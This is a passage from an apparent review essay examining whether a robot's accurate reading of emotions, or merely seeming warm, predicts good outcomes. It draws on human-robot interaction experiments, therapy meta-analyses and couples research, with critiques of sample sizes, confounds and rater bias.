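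Participants who preferred the adapted apology had been read slightly more accurately than those who preferred the fixed one (.697 against .678), but the difference wasn't significant. This is weak evidence that accuracy made no difference, because only nine people preferred the fixed apology. With groups of 31 and 9, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more, and the observed difference was about 0.4.

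The preference for the adapted apologies has simpler explanations than accurate emotion reading. The adapted apologies were longer and kinder. One began "I sincerely apologize for the significant delay, and I appreciate your patience", which would suit almost anybody whose delivery was late. The interviewer also asked whether people preferred "the emotion-aware apology or the non-emotion-aware one", which makes the emotion-aware apology sound like the right answer. A yoked control would suit this study well. Each participant would hear one apology written for their own reaction and one written for somebody else's, and the interviewer would call them "the first" and "the second".

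### Added emotion, added tone and added information

In *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues, 2025), a Nao robot interviewed students about sleep, caffeine and exams. In the emotional version, software guessed the emotion in each answer from its words, and the robot worded its next question to express the same emotion and changed its eye colour to match. In the neutral version, the wording was plain and the eye lights were off.

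Students scored the emotional robot higher on both halves of PETS, by about 1.2 standard deviations for emotional responsiveness and 0.8 for understanding and trust. The paper reports a p-value of .0003 for the second difference, but its test statistic corresponds to about .02, so that result is less certain than reported. The students' opinions about sleep and caffeine hardly changed.

These effects are large, but the robot's reading of emotions, its wording and its eyes all changed together. It also spoke about its own feelings, such as frustration or disgust at the thought of caffeine. A version that expressed emotions at random, with the same coloured eyes, might have scored almost as well.

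Buracchio and colleagues measured accuracy. Three annotators labelled the emotion in each of a student's 12 answers, and the robot earned one point for a match and half a point for a neighbouring emotion. The researchers then dropped three sessions in which the robot scored below 75%, a score it could reach with six matches and six near misses. This left 19 students in the emotional group and 15 in the neutral one. Excluding these sessions was reasonable for testing alignment that works, but it discarded the sessions in which an emotional robot misread people. It would have been more informative to keep every complete session and check whether students rated the robot higher when it read them better.

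Darwesh, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs*, varied tone but not empathic accuracy. Sixty people talked to either a Pepper robot or a voice chatbot, both running GPT-4o and prompted to use either an empathetic or a neutral tone. The conversation was about Katie Banks, a fictional young woman in financial trouble, and whether the participant would volunteer to help her. Katie wasn't part of the conversation, so the study didn't test how accurately the robot read anyone's feelings.

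Neither the tone nor the body made a significant difference on any measure. The average perceived empathy score was 25.3 for the empathetic robot and 25.7 for the neutral one, and 24.1 for the empathetic chatbot and 24.8 for the neutral one, so people found the neutral versions very slightly more empathic. This suggests that the two prompts didn't produce noticeably different behaviour, as Darwesh and colleagues acknowledge. If so, the study can't show what a warm tone does. The statistics also need checking, because 60 people in four groups should give 3 and 56 degrees of freedom, but the paper reports 3 and 26, which would fit 30 people.

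*Closing the Affective Loop* (Pang, Kennington and Kawahara, 2026) came closest to varying the robot's information while keeping its warmth constant. Five people each talked for five minutes to two versions of a Misty II, a small robot with a face on a screen. The prompt for both versions described an attentive listener who gives emotional support. One version also received estimates of the speaker's emotions, based on their words and face, and of the emotions the robot itself had just expressed.

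The extra information raised the average rating from 4.75 to 5.10 out of 7. The largest gains were for praising the user (4.40 to 5.40) and encouraging them (5.40 to 6.20). Ratings for "The robot understood my talk" fell from 5.40 to 5.20. With five people, that drop is equivalent to one person giving a rating one point lower, which is too little evidence to conclude that reading emotions made the robot seem kinder but no more understanding.

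Even with many more people, the design couldn't show whether the accuracy of the emotion scores matters. A prompt full of emotion scores may lead a language model to write more emotional replies whether or not the scores are right, and Pang and colleagues didn't compare the scores with people's own reports. Giving the robot another person's scores would test this.

### How people react to a misreading

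None of these experiments shows how people react when a robot they are talking to gets their feelings wrong, but some offer hints. Hong and colleagues report that most people with no experience of service robots still found the adapted apology sincere when the robot had misread them. One of the students whom Buracchio and colleagues excluded said the robot didn't fully understand their answers, and the robot had scored only 67% on that student's emotions.

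The reactions may differ because some mistakes are easier to notice. "I appreciate your patience" hardly reveals which emotion the robot detected. Another of Hong and colleagues' adapted apologies began "What a wonderful laugh!", and a person who hadn't laughed would notice the mistake at once. An experiment on misreadings should therefore record both how specific and how accurate the robot's remarks were.

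A minority of Hong and colleagues' participants, particularly those who had worked with robots, were unconvinced by the adapted apology. One found the repeated apologising "very disrespectful", and another saw the robot as a stand-in for its operator. People who use a robot every day may come to react the same way, but a single session can't show whether they do.

Research on other kinds of error suggests that a friendly manner does little to protect trust. According to humanoid.guide's *Pepper study finds expressive errors erode humanoid robot trust*, 50 young men made decisions with a Pepper robot that sometimes interrupted them or made illogical suggestions. The robot gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some participants and stayed motionless with the rest. The errors reduced trust in both groups and made people less willing to take the robot's advice. When the expressive robot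 made errors, brain activity increased in regions that help people work out others' intentions, which may mean that participants saw the errors more as bad manners than as machine faults.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) examined how people respond to a robot's mistakes on construction-style tasks. When the robot responded expressively after an error, people felt better about the interaction, but their belief in its reliability only partly recovered. Pessimistic participants cared more about whether the robot corrected the mistake. Similarly, people liked the Temi's kinder apology, but it did not increase their trust in the robot.

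The same may not apply to misread feelings. A robot that stops too far away to hand over sweets has failed at its task even if it apologises, but a robot that misreads a tired person as sad may still give them the company they wanted. How serious the mistake is probably matters too. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, plan to cross mild and severe errors by a warehouse robot with ordinary and humorous apologies. They expect humour to help after a mild error and to lose its advantage or backfire after a severe one. By the same logic, a robot could probably joke about having mistaken tiredness for sadness, but not about having mistaken grief for boredom.

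### How many people such an experiment needs

Small studies can detect the combined effect of accuracy and warmth when it is large, as in Buracchio and colleagues' experiment. Separating the two takes many more people, because one of them may contribute only a little. Suppose that accuracy raises ratings by 0.3 standard deviations. Researchers usually want at least 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real, and *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy* (2024) cites the same minimum. The number of people needed at each level of a factor is then

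*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175

where 1.96 is the cut-off for significance at the 5% level and 0.84 is the allowance for 80% power. In the 2 by 2 design, that means 175 people who hear a correct reading and 175 who hear an incorrect one. The same 350 people also provide the comparison between warm and plain delivery, so each of the four versions needs about 88.

Testing whether warmth changes the effect of accuracy requires many more participants, because the researcher has to estimate that effect separately for each manner and subtract one estimate from the other. Detecting a difference of 0.3 between the two effects takes about 1,400 people.

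An experiment needs fewer participants if each person meets both versions of the robot. If people's ratings of the two versions correlate at .50, about 90 people are enough to detect a difference of 0.3 between the versions. But after the robot misreads someone, that person may distrust its next reading even if it is right.

The last column of this table gives the smallest difference, in standard deviations, that each study had an 80% chance of detecting. It assumes equal group sizes where the exact split is unknown, and a correlation of .50 where each person met both versions.

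| Study | People analysed | What the researchers varied | What changed with it | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bickmore and Schulman | 15, each met both versions | Sympathetic or indifferent reply | Menu or free speech | 0.8 |
| Leite's chess robot | 31 | Empathy for one player | Reading, kindness, being left out | 1.0 |
| Cramer and colleagues | 133 | Whether the response fitted the situation | Cheerfulness, within each situation | 0.6 overall, 0.9 within one situation |
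| Buracchio and colleagues | 34 | Emotional or neutral robot | Reading, wording, eye lights | 1.0 |
| Darwesh and colleagues | 60 | Tone and body | Tone barely noticeable | 0.7 for tone |
| Hong and colleagues | 40, each met both versions | Adapted or fixed apology | Length and kindness | 0.45 |
| Pang and colleagues | 5, each met both versions | Emotion estimates in the prompt | Estimates of the robot's own emotions | 1.7 |

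None of these studies could reliably detect an effect of 0.3, so a null result in any of them is weak evidence about whether accuracy has a modest effect. Their significant results may overstate the effect. If the true effect is 0.3 and a difference has to reach 0.6 to count as significant, every significant result in the right direction will be at least twice the true size. This caution applies to the result for the cheerful robot in the bad situation, where the groups had only about 22 people each.

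## Which measure predicts good outcomes between people

Most experiments on robot empathy end with a rating, but accuracy and warmth matter mainly because of how they affect the person later. Psychologists have studied these effects for decades in therapists and couples. In both, people who feel understood tend to do better, while the accuracy of the other person's inferences is a much weaker predictor of outcomes. The difference between the two measures is probably smaller than it looks, because many of the studies measured accuracy badly and had the same person rate both the empathy and the outcome.

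### Therapists and their clients

In their 2011 review, Elliott and colleagues pooled 59 samples of therapy clients, 3,599 people in all. The outcomes included changes in symptoms, ratings of improvement and satisfaction with the therapy. Empathy correlated .31 with outcome overall, which accounts for about 9% of the differences between clients. The correlation depended on who or what measured the empathy:

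| Measure of empathy | Results pooled | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Client's rating | 38 | .32 |
| Outside observer's rating | 27 | .25 |
| Therapist's own rating | 11 | .20 |
| Empathic accuracy | 5 | .08 |

Clients' ratings predicted outcome significantly better than accuracy did, but not significantly better than observers' or therapists' ratings. The estimate for accuracy is based on only five results. If they came from samples of average size (61 clients), its 95% confidence interval would run from about −.03 to .19.

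These studies also measured a crude kind of accuracy. Therapists typically predicted clients' answers to a personality questionnaire or a list of symptoms, which gives the kind of score that Cronbach had criticised in the 1950s. Predicting those answers has little to do with noticing, halfway through a session, that a client has gone from sad to angry. Ickes's method would test whether therapists notice such changes, but when the review appeared nobody had yet used it to predict the outcome of therapy.

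*Therapist empathy and client outcome*, the updated review by Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), covers 82 samples and 6,138 clients. The overall correlation between empathy and outcome was .28, and ratings by clients, observers and therapists still predicted outcome better than accuracy did. Clients' ratings were again the best predictor, according to a summary by the website Mad in America. Both reviews found large differences between studies, so the average may be a poor guide to any particular kind of therapy.

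Accuracy looks more useful in studies that measure it session by session. In *Therapists' Empathic Accuracy Toward Their Clients' Emotions*, Atzil-Slonim, Bar-Kalifa and colleagues (2019) followed 93 clients of 62 therapists. After each session, clients rated the emotions they had felt during it, and therapists rated what they thought the client had felt. Clients also reported their symptoms before each session. Therapists tracked their clients' emotions, especially negative ones, but overestimated negative emotions and underestimated positive ones. When they misjudged a client's positive emotions, the client reported more symptoms at the next session.

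Perhaps a therapist who expects trouble misses good news. A client who arrives proud of having gone to a party, but spends the hour discussing what went wrong there, may well go home feeling worse. The misjudgement came before the symptoms, which supports this explanation. But a client who was already getting worse might be harder to read that week and more unwell the next.

Stolowicz-Melman, Lazarus and Atzil-Slonim (2023), in *Is Empathic Accuracy Enough?*, studied 81 clients of 50 therapists in much the same way, but used clients' ratings of the session as the outcome. Accuracy about negative emotions, but not positive ones, was associated with higher session ratings. The two studies' results differ on which emotions matter. That may be because a good session and a better week are different outcomes, or because one of the results is due to chance.

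The second study also found that the benefit of accuracy depended on how often therapists used exploratory techniques, which help clients look further into their feelings. The benefit did not depend on how often they used directive techniques, such as giving advice. This fits the chain from state to outcome, in which a correct inference can help only if the response uses it.

### Counting empathic remarks

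Therapists might try to make clients feel understood by telling them what they seem to be saying or feeling. Many training programmes teach these remarks, called *empathic reflections*. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) pooled 43 samples with 2,710 clients and found almost no connection between reflections and results. The correlation was .02 within sessions, .01 just after them and .03 at the end of therapy. Complex reflections did no better than simple ones.

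The studies counted reflections without judging their quality, so a perceptive remark counted the same as a clumsy one. Therapists may also reflect more when a client is struggling, which would hide some of the benefit. Still, the result is a reason for caution about language models' templated replies, which raters liked. Those replies rely on paraphrases, and the number of such remarks a therapist makes did not predict recovery.

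The exchange after the remark may matter more. The 2023 review describes a client, Paula, whose therapist guessed wrongly that she was criticising herself. Paula said nothing at first, then sighed, stayed silent for another 8.8 seconds and finally said "no". The therapist had missed the earlier signs that she was about to disagree. In a better exchange later in the therapy, the therapist summed up what Paula had just said and she agreed at once. Elliott and colleagues advise therapists to sound more tentative the further a guess goes beyond the client's own words, and to correct it if the client hesitates. A robot could follow the same advice if it can tell whether a person is silent because they doubt the guess or because they are thinking.

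Nook and Zaki (2026) argue that how much a therapist should share a client's feelings depends on the treatment. In exposure therapy, where clients face what they fear, the therapist has to share less of the client's distress, because a therapist who feels a client's panic too strongly might end an exercise that was about to work. In motivational interviewing, which helps people find their own reasons to change, the therapist has to share more.

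### Couples

In *Investigating the role of two types of understanding in relationship well-being*, Pollmann and Finkenauer (2009) compared feeling understood with being known. They visited 199 newlywed couples within three months of their wedding and again about nine months later. Each spouse rated how well the other understood them, then answered questions about themselves and predicted the other's answers. The questions covered personality, forgiveness, kind and unkind acts in the past week, and which of 12 restaurant dishes each would order.

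Spouses knew each other fairly well, getting about nine of the 12 dishes right. But people whose spouses knew them better did not feel better understood. Feeling understood correlated .44 to .57 with three measures of how well the marriage was going, while knowledge had few effects, and those were weak. Feeling understood also predicted later trust and adjustment (how well a couple agrees, handles conflict and shows affection), after allowing for earlier levels of each. Knowledge significantly predicted later well-being in one of 84 tests, when chance alone would produce about four significant results.

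This is good evidence that knowing a spouse's taste in food does little for a marriage, but weaker evidence about accuracy in general, because some of the knowledge scores were very noisy. The forgiveness score, for example, was a correlation between just four predictions and four answers, so even a correlation of .90 could easily be chance. Scores in one area were mostly unrelated to scores in another, so there was no sign of a general skill at knowing one's spouse. None of the questions were about what a spouse was feeling at a given moment, and Pollmann and Finkenauer suggest that this kind of accuracy might be closer to what people mean by being understood.

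Cohen, Schulz and colleagues (2012), in *Eye of the Beholder*, did measure feelings in the moment. They asked 156 couples to discuss incidents in which one partner had upset the other. The couples then watched six 30-second clips of their most emotional moments. For each clip, they rated their own emotions, their partner's emotions, and the statement "My partner was trying to understand me".

A woman's belief that her partner was trying predicted her satisfaction with the relationship better than his accuracy about her negative emotions did. Still, both women and men were more satisfied when their partner read their negative emotions well (standardised effects of .21 and .18, respectively). Someone may value a partner's effort even when the guess is wrong, just as the nurse may appreciate the kind robot's attempt.

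In *Feeling known predicts relationship satisfaction*, Schroeder and Fishbach (2023) report seven studies with 2,036 people. Believing that the other person knows you generally predicted satisfaction better than believing that you know them, except in relationships where people received little support. They conclude that people value being known partly because they want help, and others have to know them to give it. The studies measured only beliefs, so they can't show whether the people who felt known were actually known.

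The best overall estimate of how empathic accuracy relates to satisfaction in couples comes from a meta-analysis of 21 studies with 2,739 people. In all the studies, researchers recorded couples talking and had them infer each other's thoughts or feelings, as in Ickes's method. The correlation between accuracy and satisfaction was .134, which means accuracy accounts for about 2% of the differences in satisfaction. The correlation was .171 for negative emotions and .068, which was not significant, for positive ones. Accuracy was linked about as strongly to the satisfaction of the person making the inferences as to that of their partner.

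*Are Empathic People Better Adjusted?* (2023) tested accuracy on a larger scale, with 1,126 Canadian students and 2,205 people who knew them. Students who were better at recognising emotions had more satisfying relationships, according to both themselves and the people who knew them. Students who merely believed they were good at it were more satisfied with life, but not with their relationships. These associations held after the researchers allowed for cognitive ability. However, the study measured a general skill at recognising emotions, not accuracy about a particular person.

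### When accuracy hurts

*Motivated inaccuracy* is the tendency to misread a partner when the truth would threaten the relationship. Ickes and the psychologist Jeffry Simpson proposed that it protects couples, and that accuracy helps mainly when the subject is harmless. Suppose the nurse's husband goes quiet at dinner because he is wondering whether he would be happier alone. If she reads him correctly, she will be hurt, and they may have a fight that ends the marriage. If she decides he is worried about work, his doubt may pass.

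Cohen and colleagues describe two studies in which reading a partner accurately was associated with worse outcomes. Among dating couples who felt insecure about the relationship, those who read each other less accurately were more likely to be together several months later. Among married couples discussing an unresolved problem, people felt less close to their partner if they accurately read thoughts that threatened the relationship. *Love Lost in Translation* gives the example of a partner looking at an attractive potential mate, where reading the partner's thoughts correctly reduces intimacy.

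Other results go against motivated inaccuracy. Women in Cohen and colleagues' own study were more satisfied when they accurately read their partner's negative emotions, and the meta-analysis found that accuracy helped more with negative emotions than with positive ones. *Messenger-based assessment of empathic accuracy in couples' smartphone communication* notes that recent studies haven't fully confirmed motivated inaccuracy, although it does appear in groups with severe psychological symptoms. Part of the disagreement may come from treating all negative emotions as threats to the relationship, when some, such as irritation about the dishes, rarely are.

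The answer also depends on whose benefit researchers measure. In *Accurate where it counts* (2018), 36 couples kept diaries for 21 days and another 77 for 35 days, recording their own bad moods and their guesses about each other's. On days with a conflict, people found their partner more responsive if the partner had read their mood accurately, but less responsive if they themselves had read the partner's mood accurately.

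The second effect is no reason to make a robot less accurate, because a robot has no marriage to protect. It may still need tact. Saying "You sound as if you're thinking of leaving him" could do the same damage as an accurate spouse, but to the user.

### Who rates the outcome

The comparison in the therapy figures is biased towards perceived empathy, which appears to matter four times as much as accuracy. A client who likes to think well of people will probably rate the therapist as more understanding and the therapy as more successful. This *shared-rater bias* works like the halo effect, except that it links the rating to the outcome. If this tendency to think well of people accounts for 15% of the variation in each rating, the two will correlate .15 even if they have nothing else in common. The bias raises the correlation between accuracy and outcome much less, because an accuracy score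 compares two people's answers.

The client's outlook could explain the whole correlation of .32 only if it accounted for 32% of the variation in both ratings. That is unlikely in therapy, because observers don't share the client's outlook and their ratings still correlated .25 with outcome. However, observers can tell from a tape that a client is getting better, and may credit the therapist. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, a language model assessed 1,573 therapy sessions, and therapists' empathy still had a small but consistent link with how much clients disclosed next, though disclosing more doesn't mean a client is recovering.

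Among the newlyweds, changing the rater made a bigger difference. People's well-being in the marriage correlated .44 to .57 with their own belief that their spouse understood them, but only .11 to .21 with the spouse's belief that he or she understood them. Shared-rater bias probably explains some of that gap. The rest may be because spouses are poor judges of how understanding they are.

Outcomes that depend less on opinion would help, since a good opinion of one's spouse may raise a satisfaction score but should have less effect on physical function. *The impact of emojis on perceived responsiveness and relationship satisfaction* cites a study of people with knee arthritis, in which those with more responsive spouses had better physical function over time.

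### Which came first

Improvement can also cause the rating. A client who has started sleeping again may look back on the therapist as understanding, even if the sleep came from a change of job. Some studies in the 2011 review measured empathy, or something like it, separately from the therapy. Others used statistical models to compare whether empathy leads to improvement or the reverse. Elliott and colleagues say the evidence is consistent with empathy helping clients but can't prove it. Randomly assigning clients to unempathic therapists would be the obvious test, but it would be unethical.

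Researchers could instead train some therapists to read emotions better and see whether their clients improve. This would require something other than ordinary psychotherapy training, because *Trainee psychotherapists' emotion recognition accuracy during 1.5 years of psychotherapy education* reports that the trainees' accuracy didn't improve.

The newlywed study offers a partial check because it measured everything twice. At the first visit, feeling understood correlated .44 with adjustment. Adjustment at the two visits correlated only .55, so if feeling understood were only a by-product of how well things were going at the time, its correlation with later adjustment should be .44 × .55 = .24, or about .28 after allowing for noise in the adjustment scale. The actual correlation with later adjustment was also .44.

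So the feeling reflected more than a good month. But a consistently positive outlook would produce the same pattern, because it would raise the rating of understanding and both ratings of the marriage. Measuring twice makes reverse causation less likely, but it doesn't remove shared-rater bias, which arises when the same person gives all the ratings.

### Correcting for noise

Random error in a measure weakens its correlation with everything else. If researchers know how reliable each measure is, they can estimate what the correlation would be without the error:

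corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Elliott and colleagues don't give reliabilities for the accuracy scores, so any correction rests on assumptions. Suppose the reliability is .40 for accuracy, .90 for clients' ratings of empathy and .80 for outcome. Then:

- for accuracy, .08 / √(.40 × .80) = .14;
- for client-rated empathy, .32 / √(.90 × .80) = .38.

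A reliability of .90 is a reasonable assumption for a good questionnaire. *Perceived Partner Responsiveness Forecasts Behavioral Intimacy as Measured by Affectionate Touch* reports reliabilities of .92 to .95 for responsiveness in couples, which is a similar concept. The reliability of .40 for accuracy is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. The two corrected correlations would be equal only if the reliability of accuracy were about .06, which would make the scores almost pure noise.

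However, noise and the small number of studies could together account for most of the gap. If the true figure were .19, the top of the confidence interval, the same correction would raise it to .34, close to the .38 for clients' ratings. The therapy data therefore make it likely that perceived empathy predicts outcome better than this old kind of accuracy, but are too imprecise to show by how much.

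Noise is a less convincing explanation in Cohen and colleagues' study, where accuracy scores had reliabilities of .85 to .91, about the same as ratings of the partner's effort. Those figures may overstate how reliable the accuracy scores are, though. The negative score combined accuracy for seven similar emotions, including "angry" and "irritated". Someone who recognises one will usually recognise the other, so the scores for these emotions can agree even if the person's accuracy would be different in another conversation.

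A limited range of accuracy also weakens a correlation. Therapists and spouses can all tell grief from boredom, so these studies compare people who read emotions well with people who read them slightly better. Robots may vary far more in accuracy. If their accuracy varied twice as widely as therapists' does, and each gain in accuracy improved outcomes by the same amount, the corrected correlation of .14 would rise to about .27. A weak correlation among people therefore doesn't justify accepting a robot that is much less accurate than any of them.

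The therapy studies didn't compare accuracy with warmth as predictors of outcomes. Most clients who rated empathy used the understanding items of the Barrett-Lennard inventory. Observers using the early scales judged whether the therapist's reply detracted from what the client had said, matched it or carried it further, which required some idea of whether the therapist had understood the client. These results support making people feel understood, but they provide less evidence about a robot that seems friendly while showing no sign of understanding.

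### How far feeling understood depends on being understood

If accuracy improves outcomes by making people feel understood, it should predict outcomes less well than feeling understood does, because it comes earlier in the chain. With the corrected figures, accuracy would need a correlation of just under .40 with feeling understood to have a correlation of .14 with outcome. The old questionnaire scores probably correlated less strongly than that, since they had little connection with clients' ratings of empathy. But the calculation shows that a low correlation with outcome doesn't make accuracy useless. An analysis that controls for feeling understood might find that accuracy no longer matters only because it has removed the route by which accuracy helps.

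Several studies suggest that feeling understood has some basis in fact. Pollmann and Finkenauer cite Lemay, Clark and Feeney, who found that people based their view of a partner's responsiveness partly on how responsive the partner really was. *Understanding the Links Between Perceiving Gratitude and Romantic Relationship Satisfaction* cites evidence that people feel better understood by partners who see their qualities accurately, but it also cites conflicting research. Among the newlyweds, people's sense of being understood correlated .27 with their spouse's claim to understand them, but was not clearly related to what the spouse actually knew.

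The diary data from couples may explain some of this inconsistency, because accuracy had no consistent effect on days without a conflict. People have a reason to check whether the other person has understood them after an argument, but on an ordinary evening a general question like "long day?" suits almost any mood.

On those ordinary days, people found their partner more responsive when the partner judged their mood too negatively than when the partner judged it too positively. The kind robot also errs on the negative side when it takes the nurse's tiredness for sadness, so this mistake may make her feel better cared for on a quiet morning.

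## Which measure predicts good outcomes with robots and chatbots

Psychologists have followed therapy clients and couples for months or years, but most studies of empathic machines stop a few minutes after the conversation. Users rate how empathic the machine seemed and how much better they feel on the same form, so shared-rater bias can make the two ratings agree regardless of what the machine did. Some evidence suggests that people who find a robot empathic report small benefits over a couple of weeks. Very little evidence covers health or learning over months, and nobody seems to have tested whether a robot's empathic accuracy predicts any later outcome.

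### Straight after the conversation

The most impressive immediate results come from written replies. In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) asked 431 people to imagine that a stranger had sent them an abusive comment on social media. Each person read three replies to their request for support, one from GPT-4o, one from a mental health professional and one from a member of the public, and rated them on 7-point scales.

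| Average rating | GPT-4o | Professionals | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt heard | 5.43 | 4.15 | 4.39 |
| Felt able to cope | 5.45 | 3.83 | 3.96 |

Bergner and colleagues had collected all the replies in an earlier study, so no reply responded to anything about the person reading it. GPT-4o therefore can't have got these ratings by working out how each reader felt. At best, the replies had what Cronbach called stereotype accuracy, meaning they fitted how people generally feel after an insult.

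The replies had a larger effect on coping (about 1.1 standard deviations) than on feeling heard (0.7 to 0.8). Bergner and colleagues conclude that the replies helped people cope by making them feel heard, but if that were the only route, the effect on coping should be smaller, since not everyone who feels heard will feel more able to cope. The advice in the replies probably explains the rest of the effect. One coping question was whether the reply helped people make a plan of action, and in the earlier study, replies from language models contained an average of 5.6 suggested ways of coping, compared with 1.3 in replies from humans.

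An immediate rating also can't show whether the advice was good. About 65% of the models' suggestions involved engaging with the problem, for example by confronting or reporting the harasser, compared with 44% of the professionals'. Someone who confronts a person who threatened them may feel capable at first but regret it days later. The results were similar among the 239 participants who had experienced online harassment, but they were also rating replies to an imagined comment.

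Robots also do well in the first few minutes. In *Personalized Socially Assistive Robots With End-to-End Speech-Language Models For Well-Being Support* (2025), people who talked to a robot for 15 minutes found it empathetic and said it helped them appreciate parts of their lives, though several found it too positive. One participant felt comfortable because a robot "can't judge you". Participants' comments suggest that they rated the robot as empathetic partly because they hadn't expected much, so people with higher expectations might rate it lower.

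### Coaching by text for six weeks

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, followed people for long enough to see whether their behaviour changed. They built three WhatsApp chatbots that used GPT-4o to coach people to exercise more. They told the plain version not to be empathetic and let the standard version respond as the model normally would. The most empathic version looked for moments that called for empathy, such as self-criticism, and responded as health professionals tend to. People switched versions every week for six weeks, using each one twice.

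Participants could hardly tell the three versions apart. Some rated the plain one as the most empathic, although Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rated the conversations for expressed empathy, scored it clearly lower than the other two. On average, participants enjoyed the plain version slightly more than the most empathic one (3.86 vs. 3.70) and found it better at relieving stress (3.72 vs. 3.22). Yet their reported daily steps fell by an average of 96 over a week with the plain version, and rose by 82 with the standard version and 99 with the most empathic one.

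Li, Liang and colleagues suggest that empathy can motivate people who don't notice it. That is possible, but none of these differences in ratings or steps was statistically significant. Only 13 of the 33 people who started are in the analysis, and they reported their own steps. The spread of the weekly changes ranged from 824 to 1,346 steps across versions, so chance could easily explain a gap of about 195 steps between the plain and most empathic versions. If those spreads are standard deviations, a study would need about 260 people to detect such a gap reliably.

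Steps rose over the six weeks, with no reliable difference between the three versions. Several participants said the chatbot kept them accountable, and one felt pressure to do something because it would ask again, as it did in all three versions.

Two results did reach significance. Compared with the plain version, the most empathic one was associated with a better trend in people's intention to follow the advice (p = .031) and in their confidence that they could (p = .047). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for even two tests. The paper also reports that intention fell by 0.09 points a day with the plain version, but that would be a drop of nearly four points over six weeks, and the average stayed above 4 on a 5-point scale. The real figure is probably 0.009. Intention would then have fallen slightly with the plain version and stayed about level with the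 most empathic one, which added 0.011 points a day.

Fewer people dropped out after talking to the more empathic versions, which fits the same pattern but is no more conclusive. Of the 18 people who didn't finish, nine had last talked to the plain version, six to the standard one and three to the most empathic one. If the version made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still happen about one time in four.

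The study is better evidence about measurement. Users can fail to notice a difference in expressed empathy that is obvious to an outside rater, particularly when they came for something other than empathy. One participant "did not really care about it being empathetic", and most of the 106 people who answered the recruitment survey wanted a more direct coach. Two versions that such users rate as equally empathic may still affect people differently.

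### Bonds with robots over days and weeks

Robot researchers often borrow a questionnaire about the *working alliance* between a therapist and a client. Its three parts measure whether the two agree on goals, agree on the tasks that will achieve them, and have a bond. The bond part is close to perceived warmth and includes statements such as "I believe Jibo likes me".

In *Deploying a robotic positive psychology coach to improve college students' psychological well-being*, Jeong and colleagues (2022) put Jibo, a small tabletop robot, in students' dormitory rooms. It led seven sessions of about five minutes each, on exercises such as writing a letter of gratitude. Among the 35 students who finished, average wellbeing rose from 21.3 to 26.0 out of 42, and mood and readiness to change their behaviour also improved. The study had no comparison group, and more than half of these students were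 in their first autumn at university, so some of the improvement may have come from settling in.

Jibo had very little empathic accuracy. It used simple rules to classify a student's answer to "how's your day going?" as positive or negative, and it replied to negative answers with "Oh, sorry to hear that. I'm sure things will get better soon." Students still rated their bond with Jibo 3.81 out of 5 on average, higher than goals (3.39) and tasks (3.10).

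Students who agreed more with the robot about goals and tasks became readier to change (correlations of .40 and .46), but the bond, the other part of the alliance, had no significant correlation with readiness. No part of the alliance correlated significantly with wellbeing or mood. Jeong and colleagues suspect that the study was too short. It was also too small, because with 35 people a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about .46 or stronger. It would probably have missed a correlation as strong as the one between clients' ratings of empathy and the outcome of therapy (.32).

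The more agreeable students rated their alliance with the robot higher than the others did (3.68 against 3.01) and gave the exercises better marks, but they didn't improve more. Their ratings seem to have reflected their own generosity at least as much as what the robot did for them. A company that compares two robots by their ratings could therefore be misled if one robot had more agreeable users.

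*A Robotic Companion for Psychological Well-Being* (Jeong, Aymerich-Franch and colleagues, 2023) reports a longer trial, in which 70 people spent eight weeks with one of three robots. One had only the skills of a household assistant, one taught wellbeing exercises like a coach, and one led the same exercises like a supportive friend. People with the friendly robot formed the strongest alliance with it, and their wellbeing improved. This is the best evidence that a warm manner can make a robot more useful, since the coach offered the same exercises. But people reported their own wellbeing, and a friendly robot may help mainly by getting them to do the exercises.

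The study with the most direct link between perceived empathy and a later benefit also used Jibo. Shen, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots as Social Proxies for Fostering Connection and Empathy Towards Humanity*, put the robot in 40 people's homes for two weeks. People told it a story from their lives, and it replied with similar stories that other people had written. It told 19 participants that the stories came from other people and presented them to the other 21 as its own experiences.

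At the end, people who rated the robot as more empathic also showed a more favourable change in how connected they felt to others (a correlation of .34). With 40 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .03 to .59. On average, feelings of connection fell slightly, though not significantly, when the robot credited the stories to other people, and fell significantly when it claimed them as its own. So some people who found the robot empathic may only have lost less connection than the rest.

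The correlation has at least two other explanations. People who had a good fortnight may have felt closer to everyone, including the robot. The way the robot presented the stories may also have affected both ratings, since some participants didn't believe a robot had lived through them. Calculating the correlation separately for each group would test the second explanation.

The difference between the groups is sounder evidence because Shen and colleagues assigned people at random. Designers often have a robot talk about "its own" experiences because people then open up more and see it as more of a companion. In this study, people whose robot said it had no human experiences ended up feeling more connected to others than people whose robot pretended to have them. The study had no group without a robot, so it isn't clear whether either version caused a decline.

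Practice can also be mistaken for the effect of empathy. In *Tackling the Scaffolding Paradox*, the students who liked the supportive interview coach also had less social anxiety about interviews afterward, and their average score fell from 3.35 to 2.65. But they had rehearsed for interviews three times, and nobody spent all three sessions with the businesslike robot, which might have reduced their anxiety just as much.

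*Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT* (Konijn, Peeper and colleagues, 2026) measured how far students did their exercises between sessions, an outcome closer to behaviour. Thirty-nine students completed three short sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy from a text-only website, an on-screen character or a motionless Nao robot. Four others dropped out, all from the text-only group. This hints that some sort of character keeps people coming back, but the robot's body may not have been necessary, since nobody dropped out of the on-screen group either.

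### Learning and health over months

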